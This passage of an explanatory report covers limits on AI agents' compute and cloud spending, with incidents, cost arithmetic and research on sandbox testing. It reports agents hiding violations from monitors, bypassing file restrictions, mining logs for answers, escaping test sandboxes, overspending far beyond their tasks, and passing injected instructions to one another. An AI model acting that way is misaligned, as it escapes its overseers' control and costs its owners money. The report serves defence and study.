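(1 − *d*) − *cd* = 1 − (1 + *c*)*d*

Suppose monitoring catches 90% of open violations but only 10% of concealed ones. With no penalty (*c* = 0), an open violation earns 0.1 on average and a concealed one earns 0.9. With a penalty of 1, an open violation averages −0.8 and a concealed one 0.8. The penalty makes open violations worse than honest failure, but it also doubles the advantage of concealment, from 0.8 to 1.6. A harsher penalty widens the gap further, and only a penalty above 9 would make concealed violations earn less than zero on average.

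With such a large penalty, monitoring that wrongly flagged 2% of honest successes would lower their average reward from 1 to 0.8. The model might then learn to avoid anything that looks like a violation, including large but necessary tests.

Owners can reduce the model's incentive to conceal its actions by basing the decision on measurements that the rollout can't change. The host measures memory use and processor time, and a proxy outside the sandbox can count tokens, whatever the model writes about its actions. Deciding whether permitted traffic serves the task is much harder, so misuse of the network is easier to hide.

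Agents may also try to get around new restrictions. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to bypass the restriction, damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. This is one incident, and Huang and colleagues don't show that training taught the agent to respond that way. They warn that checking only the final answer can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

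Some rollouts hit a limit for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour, for example because another job on the same machine slowed them down. Amazon's system retries recognised infrastructure failures and samples a new attempt if it still can't get a verdict. This protects the training signal, but each replacement uses more resources, so it should count towards the run's total.

### A resource record for each episode

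The ROME team could trace the mining because it had timestamps for both the traffic and the episodes. Recording each episode's processor time, memory, accelerator time, tokens and outgoing traffic would make such a search faster. The owner could also compare attempts at the same task and investigate one that used fifty times as much processor time as the others.

Basic measurements need little storage. DeepSeek creates about 3 million sandboxes a day in one part of its system. If each ran for 15 minutes and produced a 100-byte record every ten seconds, the records would take up 27 GB a day. Full logs of commands and network traffic would need far more space and might contain passwords or private data.

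Records of the resources a rollout uses have to be kept where the agent can't access them. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers to their tasks, so a log inside the sandbox can help an agent cheat. An agent that can write to the log might also erase evidence of what it used.

The use of shared accelerators is harder to divide among rollouts, because one server may answer requests from thousands of them at once. Token counts give a reasonable estimate of each rollout's share, but they don't cover code that uses an accelerator directly, as the miner did. To cover such code, the owner needs separate measurements of each accelerator's activity and a list of the programs allowed to run on it.

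## Capping cloud spending and model calls

An owner can measure the activity of its own accelerators directly, but the cost of a rented machine or a hosted model depends on the provider's records and prices. The provider may take a day to calculate that cost, and an agent can spend thousands of dollars in that time.

### How use becomes a bill

When a program rents a machine or sends text to a hosted model, the provider first logs the request, including who made it and when. A separate billing system later gathers these records, converts them into the units it charges for, such as machine-hours or tokens, and multiplies each by its price. HKU SPACE's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock*, a Hong Kong college's copy of an AWS article, shows the result for Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from Anthropic and other companies. Each line covers one user, one model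 and one kind of token. For example, one user's work with Claude Sonnet appears as $0.069 for input tokens and $0.214 for output tokens.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that AWS logs a request within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to show its cost. AWS updates the billing data behind its budget tool at least once a day. In its manual, AWS warns that customers may spend past a threshold before the alert reaches them.

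Other providers update faster. Huawei Cloud updates costs in nearly real time and budgets every hour, according to its *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024). If an agent spends $272 an hour, an hour's delay leaves $272 unreported and a day's delay leaves more than $6,500.

### The agent that scanned a hobby network

The figure of $272 an hour comes from the $6,531.30 cloud bill described at the start. Lan Tian (2026) gives the original account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, because its instructions did not let it write code in repositories. It was trying to index the network and mentioned a deadline, as its AWS key would expire the following week.

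Members of DN42 discussed whether the agent was a scam or planned to scan them for weaknesses. Only its operator could see its cloud bill, so they had no reason to think about it. According to InfoQ, the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. Besides the five large machines, the agent set up load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and small programs that AWS runs on request. It then applied its setup template repeatedly and created duplicates of the whole system. After about 24 hours, the operator noticed the charge on a credit card and shut the agent down.

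The machines the agent first chose were far too large, but at an assumed $2 an hour each, five of them cost $240 a day, less than 4% of the total bill. Most of the money must have gone on the duplicates and the other services. Limiting the number of machines would therefore have helped more than choosing smaller ones.

The key's expiry date acted as a very loose time limit. At $272 an hour, a week costs about $46,000.

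A spending limit on the account works with any agent. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", and a better agent might well have picked a $5 server, but without a limit the operator would still have had no protection against its mistakes.

An alert based on the log would have warned the owner much sooner than the credit card did. If the owner had learned of the first large machine within ten minutes and taken another twenty to shut everything down, that half hour would have cost $136 at the average rate. The actual cost would probably have been lower, since the duplicates came later.

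### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Account quota | Too many machines at once | Machines within the quota that never switch off |
| Limits on machine types and regions | Expensive machines, and machines in places nobody watches | Large numbers of small machines, and services the rule doesn't mention |
| Prepaid credit | All use of one provider when the credit runs out | Use of other providers, and unlimited use if the credit refills automatically |
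| Token limit per call | One very long answer | Any number of calls |
| Token limit per run | A loop inside the run | New runs, and the cost of machines |
| Token limit per day | Further model use until the next day | A new allowance every day |
| Gateway that checks the budget before each call | Any call the remaining budget can't cover | Calls that don't go through the gateway |
| Budget action | Further use, once billing data crosses a threshold | Everything spent before the data arrives |
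| Anomaly alert | Nothing by itself | Everything until somebody responds |

Quotas and limits on machine types work immediately, because the provider refuses the request before the machine exists. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, says that an agent can do only limited damage if it can launch only small machines. That is true only if the number of machines is also limited. A thousand machines at $0.05 an hour cost $50 an hour, while a quota of 20 would cap the cost at $1 an hour.

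Cloud providers often set quotas separately for each region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. A quota of 100 machines at $2 an hour limits spending to $200 an hour in one region, but an agent with the same quota in each of ten regions can spend $2,000 an hour. An owner who works in one region should block the other nine, which also makes forgotten machines easier to find.

These rules are simpler to apply if each agent has its own account. The owner can then forbid large machines and unused models in that account without blocking colleagues who need them. As with network destinations, a list of permitted services is safer than a list of forbidden ones. For example, a rule against large machines would not have stopped the DN42 agent's load balancers.

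Prepaid credit limits the loss to the balance only if the provider refuses service when the credit runs out. When promotional credit runs out, the provider often charges the customer's card instead. If several jobs share a balance, one looping agent can use up the credit that the others depend on.

A *budget action* is an automatic response to a budget threshold, such as withdrawing permission to start machines. On AWS, it relies on the same late data as an alert. The owner can allow for the delay by acting early. If the account can spend at most *r* an hour and the data arrive *d* hours late, a budget of *B* needs a threshold of

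*B* − *r* × *d*

With a budget of $1,000, a maximum rate of $20 an hour and a delay of 24 hours, the budget action has to begin at $520, because another $480 could be spent during the delay. At $272 an hour, a day's delay costs more than the whole budget, so no threshold is low enough, and the owner first has to lower the maximum rate with a quota. The formula leaves out the time the action itself takes, and an action that only blocks new machines leaves existing ones running.

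Billing data can also be wrong. The Stack (2026) describes an error at AWS in July 2026 that showed some customers estimates in the trillions of dollars and set off false budget and anomaly alerts. AWS's alarms detected the problem after eight minutes but did not notify its engineers, who heard about it from customers more than four hours later. The wrong figures stayed up for over 34 hours. They did not affect the final bills, but a budget action triggered by them could have shut down a healthy service. Stopping new work is a safer automatic response to a doubtful figure than deleting existing resources.

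Anomaly alerts flag unusual spending, so they can catch a problem the owner did not think to set a threshold for. On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) extended its anomaly detection to models from other companies on Bedrock, including Claude. Before then, a customer using the tool could have received no warning from it about a runaway Claude bill. Anomaly alerts are weakest when waste begins on a project's first day, because there is no normal spending to compare it with.

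### Why a limit on each call does not bound a loop

Most model providers let a customer limit the length of an answer. This prevents one call from becoming very expensive, but it does not limit the total cost, because a loop has no fixed number of calls.

In *Why Your AI Agent Bill Will Surprise You*, Weber and Tanton (2026) give the example of a chatbot answer that costs $0.003. A loop that makes one such call a second costs $259 a day. Agents' calls are usually much larger. Suppose each call is limited to 100,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 4,000 output tokens at $15 per million, so that it costs at most $0.36. A loop that makes 20 calls a minute makes 28,800 a day and can cost $10,368, even if every call stays within its limits.

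A tighter limit on each call might not reduce the bill proportionally. If the model's answer breaks off mid-command, the agent may have to call the model again, and the owner then pays for two calls.

*Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a loop of this kind. The user asked Google's app-building agent for a web application and ran the code it produced, which called a Gemini model in a loop whose exit condition was never met. The post doesn't include the amount billed, and the explanation is the user's own. But it shows that such a loop can occur in a program the agent writes as well as in the agent itself. Here the agent had already finished, so a limit on its run would not have covered the program's calls.

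A limit on each run's total spending stops an ordinary loop, but not a timer or an impatient user who keeps starting new runs. A daily limit covers those too. But it resets each day, so a loop that runs from Friday evening to Monday morning can use four days' allowances, or $400 at $100 a day. Owners therefore also need a longer-term limit. They could combine the three by allowing, for example, $10 a run, $100 a day and $500 a month.

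A *gateway*, a program that every model call must pass through, keeps the running totals and can enforce all three before the money is spent. Weber and Tanton, who work for the cloud company MegazoneCloud, propose a design on AWS with this aim. The safest version reserves the highest possible cost of each call in advance. In Khan's tests, spending never exceeded the cap with this method.

Suppose $1.00 is left in the budget and three sub-agents each request a call that could cost up to $0.36. The gateway reserves $0.72 for the first two and refuses the third, because only $0.28 remains. If the first two calls cost only $0.10 each, the gateway releases the unused $0.52, and the third sub-agent can try again with $0.80 available. Reserving the maximum cost prevents overspending, but it also makes the gateway refuse some calls that the budget could have covered, mainly when little of the budget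 is left.

The gateway should hold the provider's key so that an agent can't call the model directly. If a call times out, the gateway should keep the call's budget reserved, because the provider may have done the work and charged for it. If the gateway loses its record of spending, it has to refuse calls until it recovers the record, because otherwise a crash would remove the limit.

Even a perfect token limit leaves an agent's other costs uncapped. DoiT's *More tokens, less money* (2026) reports a test on AWS in which the three agents that used the most tokens were the cheapest to run, and the three that used the fewest were the most expensive. An owner who watched only tokens would have investigated the wrong agents. Each agent ran all day in its own container service, which made up 57–80% of the cost in three of the workloads and as little as 26% in a fourth, lighter one. Agents that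 run only when someone needs them would have lower machine costs. The test covers one day in one sandbox, and DoiT sells tools for managing cloud costs.

AWS's standard cost report would not have corrected the mistake, because it combined all the agents into one line for each service. Labelling every machine with the name of its run makes it possible to add up an agent's spending on machines and tokens. The labels also help responders find leftover machines.

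### How Jamf limits its engineers

Jamf, a company that makes software for managing Apple devices, gave its engineers broad access to Bedrock and then needed a way to limit what each of them spent. HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, a copy of an article by AWS and Jamf staff, explains the system it built. Jamf avoids the billing delay by calculating the costs itself:

1. Bedrock logs each call with the user's identity, the model and the number of tokens.
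2. Every 15 minutes, a program multiplies the day's tokens by the published prices and adds them up for each engineer.
3. If an engineer has reached 80% of the daily budget, the program changes the access rules to refuse Claude Opus, the most expensive of the three models. At 100%, it refuses Claude Sonnet as well.
4. The new rules apply from the engineer's next call. They lift automatically the next day.

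Claude Haiku, the cheapest model, stays available however much an engineer spends. Administrators can grant a higher limit for a fixed period. If a model isn't on the price list, the program charges for it at the highest rate, so that new models aren't treated as free.

Because the program checks only every 15 minutes, an engineer can go over a threshold before it reacts. The overshoot is at most the hourly rate of spending multiplied by the total of the checking interval and the time the logs take to arrive, in hours. Suppose the budget is $100 a day and an agent starts looping at 8:00 under an engineer's account. It uses the best model available to it, and the loop costs $40 an hour on Opus, $24 on Sonnet or $8 on Haiku. The logs take slightly more than five minutes to arrive, and one check happens at 10:05.

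| Model | Crosses its threshold | Loses access | Day's total by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 10:00, at $80 | 10:20 | $93.33 |
| Sonnet | About 10:37, at $100 | 10:50 | $105.33 |
| Haiku | No threshold | Never | About $211 at midnight |

At the 10:05 check, spending is just below the first threshold, so the agent keeps using Opus for another 15 minutes. The delays push spending only $5.33 over the $100 budget. Haiku adds another $105 by midnight, about twenty times as much as the delays.

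One model always stays available, so this isn't a hard limit in the sense used here, though the article calls it a hard cap for each user. Jamf chose this so that engineers could keep working. That makes sense for people, who notice when the good models are gone and stop work in the evening, but a looping agent would keep calling the remaining model. For agents that run unattended, the owner should block every model at 100% of the cap.

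Delay matters more when spending is fast. If the engineer starts 20 copies of the agent, the copies spend $800 an hour on Opus and reach $80 after six minutes. In the 20 minutes before they lose access to Opus, they can spend another $267, bringing the total to about $347. Checking every minute would reduce the further spending to about $80, most of it due to the five-minute log delay. A gateway that reserved the cost of each call would prevent the further spending.

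More frequent checks cost more because they read more log data. At Jamf, each query read about 11 GB of logs, and running four separate queries per check would read more than 4 TB a day. Combining them into one query cuts this to about 1 TB, but checking every minute would raise it to nearly 16 TB. Jamf recommends smaller log records and a more efficient file format. The other parts of the system cost well under $10 a month for hundreds of engineers.

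### Amazon's $1.8 million project

A day's billing delay makes little difference if nobody checks the bill for months. On 30 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had spent $1.8 million using Claude Sonnet to match author details with products in its online shop. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, which summarises that report, the project failed after going 860% over budget, and the overspending took five months to detect. The newspaper's sources said senior engineers had presented the case at a staff meeting.

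Spending 860% over budget means spending 9.6 times the budget, so the budget was probably about $190,000. If Amazon spent the $1.8 million evenly over five months, it spent about $12,000 a day and would have used up the budget in roughly 16 days. A budget action based on day-old data would then have stopped the project after about $12,000 of overspending, less than 1% of what Amazon spent.

The engineers said that unplanned spending came from moving tasks from ordinary programs to AI models. The published accounts don't establish that an agent got stuck in a loop. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* mentions retry loops and jobs that process a whole catalogue instead of a sample, but only as general examples of how such bills arise. A model that examines millions of products once each, as instructed, could produce the same bill without a loop.

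Using Haiku, which costs a third as much as Sonnet, would have cut the bill to $600,000 for the same number of tokens, still more than three times the implied budget. Lower prices also make it easier to overlook a job that should not be running.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* also lists smaller overruns on other projects, including an extra $541,000 for a financial auditing tool and $134,000 for a system meant to speed up deliveries. Amazon told PYMNTS that these were small, isolated examples and did not reflect how its teams use AI. The three cases show that a company that sells budget tools can still miss its own overruns, but they are too few to show how common overruns are in a company of Amazon's size.

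Amazon had also ranked employees by how much AI they used. According to The Next Web, some inflated their token use to climb the ranking, and the company dropped it. An agent scored on its token use would do much the same. Amazon's engineers are now building automatic limits on what a project can spend.

### Consumption caused by outsiders

An outsider who steals an access key can spend the owner's money without touching the owner's agents. InfoQ reports that AWS charged a three-person agency $14,000 for a single day, when its bill was normally $10–15 a month. Attackers had taken the agency's access keys from a server and used them to call Claude models on Bedrock. The agency had experimented with a chatbot that used Haiku and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys allowed every use of Bedrock, and AWS had made all models available by default in 2025.

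Thieves who want to mine cryptocurrency first have to rent machines on the owner's account, which the owner can notice. Thieves with a key to a model can immediately use or resell its answers, and may never add a machine to the account. An alert on new machines would then miss the theft, so the owner also needs alerts on the number of model calls and on any use of a model that the application doesn't need.

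Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made each stolen token cheaper, and short-lived credentials would have given the thieves less time. A spending limit would have worked even if both had failed. The attackers spent $14,000 a day, so a daily limit of $10, checked before each call, would have stopped them after about a minute. The limit has to apply to the key or the account, because the attackers' calls would not have passed through a gateway that only the agency's own chatbot used.

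Outsiders with ordinary access can also drive up use by sending inputs that make a model reason for longer or call more tools. At the 658-fold increase mentioned at the start, a thousand queries that normally cost $0.01 each would cost $6,580. A limit of $0.10 per query, covering all the model and tool calls it sets off, would reduce that to $100. Unlike a limit on each call, this also caps the total cost of repeated calls within a query, though an attacker can still send more queries.

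The people an agent deals with may do this too. Lan Tian's account of the DN42 agent describes attempts to catch it in "tarpits", which keep automated visitors busy. If an agent reads whatever strangers send it, they can partly control how long it runs.

An attacker can use a spending limit to shut a service down. If a public chatbot may spend $100 a day, someone who uses up the $100 by nine in the morning makes it unavailable to everyone until midnight. Losing a day's service is usually better for the owner than an unlimited bill, but it is still a loss. If each customer also has a separate limit of $1 a day, one account can use up only 1% of the budget. An attacker would then need a hundred accounts to exhaust it, so the owner also has to make accounts hard to create in bulk.

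## Testing the limits and weighing the evidence

A daily cap of $100 on a chatbot protects its owner only if further calls are refused once the $100 is spent. Settings can fail without any sign. At Amazon, a label that should have blocked outgoing traffic failed to do so in all six sandboxes checked. An owner can find such faults early by running harmless programs that try to exceed each limit.

### Five programs for testing a sandbox

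The programs below test one of the 30 sandboxes from the earlier example. The deadline is much shorter and the spending cap much lower than in real use, to keep the tests short and cheap.

| Program | Limit | Where the program stops by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fills memory, 100 MB at a time | 8 GB | 10 GB |
| Starts processes that only wait | 1,000 processes | 1,200 processes |
| Loops without end and starts a background copy of itself | 2 cores for 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
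| Writes to disk | 20 GB | 22 GB |
| Calls a dummy service that charges a pretend $0.30 | $1 | 20 calls |

The last column shows when each program stops on its own, so that it does little damage if a limit fails. The owner should still run the programs on a machine that nobody else needs that day.

Each program should first run without its limit and reach its own stopping point. Otherwise a program that crashes at 6 GB because of a bug could be mistaken for proof that the memory limit works. The owner then switches the limit on and records whether it held, how far the program overshot it, how long the last process took to end, and how other jobs were affected. These measurements should come from the host. The programs should start through the same tool the agent uses, because a sandbox set up by hand may have different settings.

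Suppose the looping program ends after 71 seconds instead of 60. The extra 11 seconds on two cores amount to 22 core-seconds, which hardly matters. But if the background copy keeps running until it stops itself at five minutes, the deadline has failed, even though the main program ended nearly on time.

The dummy service should refuse the fourth call, since three cost $0.90 and a fourth would bring the total to $1.20. If it adds the cost only after each call, spending will exceed the $1.00 limit by $0.20. The owner should repeat the test with ten copies at once, because a test with one copy can't show what happens when several check the balance before any of them is charged. If all ten do this, they spend $3.00.

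The owner can measure the effect on other jobs by timing a fixed task in a neighbouring sandbox. If the task takes 60 seconds alone and 75 seconds while the disk program runs, it has lost a fifth of its speed even though every limit held. The disk test takes longest, because writing 20 GB at 50 MB a second takes almost seven minutes. Running the memory program in all 30 sandboxes at once also checks whether enough memory is left for the host.

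Published results of such tests are scarce and often informal. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about sandboxing, had a coding agent check Monty, a sandboxed version of Python. Its limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion all appeared to work as advertised, but his post doesn't give the number of trials. He also asked an agent to assess a sandbox that runs small virtual machines, including its limits on memory and processor time. The agent's own environment couldn't run virtual machines, so it ran the tests on GitHub's computers instead. Willison admired the solution, though it meant that the agent tested resource limits by using machines outside the environment he had started it in.

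### What 300 clean trials prove

If a limit fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

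*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the limit's failure rate is about 1%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the limit has to work. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. If one in a thousand of them ran into its memory limit, that rate would mean 31 failures. To show that a limit fails less than once in a million times, the owner would need about three million trials without a failure. That many trials are practical if each takes a second, but impractical if each takes seven minutes.

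The formula also assumes independent trials, but 300 runs of one program on one host are nearly the same trial repeated. Suppose ten of a company's 100 hosts run an old kernel that does not enforce the limit. Three hundred runs on one of the other hosts would miss the problem, while 30 runs, each on a host chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of exposing it. An owner with limited time should therefore vary the host, the load and the software version before adding repetitions.

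### Why the bound does not cover a system that searches

The 3/*n* bound applies to future runs that resemble the tests. An agent that looks for a way around a limit doesn't behave like a random sample of programs.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to request a resource and one of them gets around the limit. A test that picks ways at random has a 97% chance of missing it in 300 trials. The bound of 1% is still correct, since the true failure rate under random testing is 0.01%. An agent that tries a new way each time finds the gap after 5,000 attempts on average. It can then use the gap every time, so the limit's failure rate against that agent is 100%. A thousand agents that share notes, as OpenAI's did, would need only about five attempts each.

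Anthropic has published figures on repeated attempts at *prompt injection*, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one of the 100 would have succeeded about 9.5% of the time. The observed rate is lower, probably because a few test cases were vulnerable and most resisted every attack. The average over all test cases therefore understates the risk to the owner of a vulnerable system.

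Owners can hire people, or use other agents, to search for gaps before the real agent does. This is worth doing, but there is no equivalent of the 3/*n* rule for a failed search, which shows only that those searchers found nothing with the time and skill they had.

### A perfect score in 20 trials

In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) reports that a sandbox intercepted every high-risk command and undid every failed change. The sandbox runs harmless commands, such as listing files, directly and refuses commands on a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project's folder, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error.

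Each of the two perfect scores rests on 20 attempts. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 14%, so up to about one destructive command in seven could still get through. Even that bound is optimistic, because the evaluation made 80 attempts in all using only ten scenarios, five ordinary and five adversarial, so many of the attempts must have been repeats. Yan also defined both the scenarios and the policy that the adversarial ones tested. Someone who writes both a list of forbidden commands and the commands to test it will tend to include the same commands in both.

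The model was tiny as well, with about 26 million parameters, and would have been a weak opponent for any sandbox.

For resource use, the sandbox's design matters more than its score. The published procedure has no time limit and can undo a command only after it finishes, so a command that runs forever is never undone. If a command deletes the wrong file but reports success, the sandbox does not undo the deletion. Yan also acknowledges that small models sometimes retry a refused command repeatedly. The interception rate would stay at 100% even if an agent spent days requesting the same forbidden action.

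The copying also takes time. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. The paper reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but the two times imply 39%. Copying a 250 MB folder took most of the extra time. At the same speed, a 50 GB folder would take about six minutes to copy before each such command.

Yan points out that restoring files can't undo a request to another company's computers. If the agent has rented a machine, the sandbox would have to send a second request to switch it off. *Cordon* (2026) describes a later system that treats a whole task as one unit and tracks pending outside effects alongside changes to local files. This suits rented machines better, because cancelling a request before it is sent is much easier than reversing it afterwards. But some tasks can't finish without the rented machine, so the requests the system lets through for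 them still need a spending limit.

### What researchers have measured

Yan's sandbox is one of 39 papers in Rashidi's July 2026 survey of execution security for coding agents. The field is young, and 31 of the papers date from 2025 or 2026. Rashidi classes 17 of the 39 as defence proposals and 17 as measurements. The other five offer a general perspective or background.

The proposals include sandboxes, permission systems and ways to give agents narrower credentials. The papers usually report how many attacks the defence stopped, and Rashidi's main complaint is that the researchers built those attacks themselves. Results look much worse when the test material comes from elsewhere. One study in the survey collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub, then had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile,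 depending on the kind of bypass.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 also provided independent evidence by letting outsiders attack three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, in ordinary use. Contestants demonstrated flaws in all three, although the companies already knew about some of them. Only attacks that crossed a security boundary counted, so making an agent waste a week of computing would probably not have qualified.

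Some of the measurement studies count how often agents escape from test sandboxes or agree to run risky code. Another counted unrequested actions in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks. When the researchers removed a sentence stating the task's scope, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. This result is the closest to runaway use, because an agent that rents five huge machines for a small job is also doing something it has permission to do but wasn't asked to do. A budget would stop a series of such rentals even if a permission check approved each one.

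None of the survey's 17 categories is about resource use, and none of Rashidi's summaries describes a test of a limit on memory, processes, disk space or spending. Where papers report running times, they measure how much isolation slows the system. However, the survey doesn't include a count of how many of the 39 papers measured resource use at all, and a single author compiled it from a search that was not exhaustive. The search terms included "sandbox" and "access control" but not "quota" or "budget". Research on resource limits does exist, including Khan's spending tests and the memory recordings by Zheng and colleagues, which the survey doesn't list. This research seems to have developed separately, among people who study operating systems and costs.

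### OWASP's advice compared with the evidence

Many companies take their security checklist from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks the main risks in software. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends 15 measures and gives no test results for them. Ten bear directly on how much a system can use:

| OWASP's measure | Evidence on resource use |
|---|---|
| Limits on input size | They cap the cost of one call; by simple arithmetic, a loop of small calls can still cost thousands of dollars a day |
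| Rate limits and user quotas | They cap speed, but in Khan's tests, limits on the number of calls let spending reach 1,395% of the budget |
| Managing resource allocation | Li and colleagues got at least 3.8 times as much work from a shared machine, with no cap on the total |
| Timeouts and throttling | In all six frameworks Khan tested, some work could still take effect after a cancellation |
| Sandboxing and restricted network access | Success in many small tests; failures at OpenAI, often through shared services |
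| Logging and anomaly detection | Alerts revealed several incidents, but some led to no action for days |
| Graceful degradation | Jamf keeps a cheap model available at all times, and a looping agent could go on calling it |
| Limits on queued actions, with automatic scaling | At Amazon, 4.3% of gradings in one experiment got around a cap on sandboxes |
| Training against hostile queries | Anthropic's figures cover injected instructions, not expensive queries |
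| Access controls | PORTICO blocked all 10 attempts to reuse an expired permission |

The other five measures would do little to stop a runaway agent. Hiding the model's internal probabilities and watermarking its output mainly protect against copying or misuse. OWASP also recommends filtering out "glitch tokens", rare pieces of text that make a model misbehave, and requiring approval before a new model enters use. A central inventory of models might help a little, since an owner who knows which models the company needs can block the rest.

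Automatic scaling adds machines when demand rises, which keeps a service running under heavy load. If the load comes from a loop, the operator pays for extra machines instead of having an outage, so the number of machines needs a cap as well.

The evidence that monitoring detects problems is stronger than the evidence that it contains them. Alderson writes in *AI safety vs security* that "Detection is not containment" and quotes Anthropic's admission in August 2026 that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

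OWASP leaves out a budget check before every call, although it lists "denial of wallet", an attack that runs up the victim's bill, as a danger. Khan's tests give this control some of the best experimental support of any. The omission may come from OWASP's focus on outsiders, since all six of its example scenarios begin with an attacker rather than an owner's agent that fails to stop. Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* partly fills the gap by adding blocks on runaway agents and manual approval for expensive actions. Approval works best when requests are rare, as Claude Code's permission prompts showed.

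### What incidents can and cannot tell an owner

A controlled measurement, such as Khan's, is the most direct evidence that a limit works because someone else can repeat it, but it covers only the conditions of the test. Developers' reports describe real systems under real load, but the developer chooses what to publish. Admissions of failure in these reports deserve more trust than claims of success, since a company gains little by inventing a flaw in its own proxy.

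Incidents prove that containment can fail, but they are little evidence of how often it does, because nobody publishes a report when a memory limit stops a program at 8 GB. Someone who learned about containment only from the news would therefore think it nearly always fails.

Reports of such failures rarely include the total number of runs, but Anthropic provided one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. According to Willison, it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A review at the UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, mostly because Anthropic searched a large archive, while the institute examined a group of related tests after one of them had raised an alarm.

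Neither figure measures the strength of a sandbox. In Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with a partner had left Claude with internet access, although it had been told in its instructions that it had none. One of those runs is relevant to resource use. Claude needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. All of them failed, and it found a free alternative.

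Failures go unreported too. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident, from April, only because another company's trouble prompted it to search. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) collects similar stories from security firms. At Armadin, a start-up, an agent in a basic hacking exercise tried to break out of its virtual machine to check whether the answer was outside. In another firm's test, an agent moved on to other systems after someone misconfigured a firewall. These accounts surfaced after the OpenAI incident made the subject newsworthy. The published record therefore omits most successes and an unknown number of failures, and counting incidents can't show which group is larger.

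### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

In tests, highly capable models have escaped from both containers and virtual machines. Security specialists and AI safety researchers draw different conclusions from these results.

Many security specialists blame poor engineering. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes an open model from 2025 with the right software around it could have done much the same in most networks. He thinks the July incident surprised only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) likewise attribute the incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people built. If they are right, better sandboxes would largely solve the problem.

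The security company Trail of Bits tested a model with strong hacking skills and concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such an agent, because there is too much software to attack, including seemingly harmless features such as a display. Schneier (2026) endorses that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. The flaws that OpenAI's models found in gVisor, Kata Containers and the Linux kernel also support it, since expert teams maintain all three and careful configuration would not have removed the flaws.

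Green, who wrote in September 2026 that he was mostly trying to referee other people's arguments, accepts much of the security specialists' criticism of OpenAI. But in a passage that Willison quotes, he also raises a problem that stronger sandboxes don't solve. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could pass each other instructions that change what the recipients do, much as OpenAI's agents did through the package service. Green compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He adds that OpenAI has shown models passing on such self-copying instructions, although nobody has yet seen this happen outside testing.

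Messages that spread this way could multiply resource use just as sub-agents can. Total use might keep growing even if every sandbox worked and every agent stayed within its own budget.

Read-only access, the obvious remedy for a package server, doesn't work for email, because an assistant that can't send messages is of little use. So the disagreement depends partly on the agent's purpose. A coding agent with four permitted destinations can be almost completely isolated, unlike an office assistant. CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, makes a related point about an agent whose permissions controlled which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change.

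In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle position. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that nobody has solved how to control more capable agents. They expect companies to achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment, the attempt to give models the right aims. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which matters for the whole dispute because effective methods only help if companies use them.

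On current evidence, relying on a model's judgement looks worse than using a sandbox. Claude Code's automatic mode approves or refuses actions without asking the user, and Anthropic says it catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on it that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but the automatic mode refused that command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with a restricted network and monitoring.

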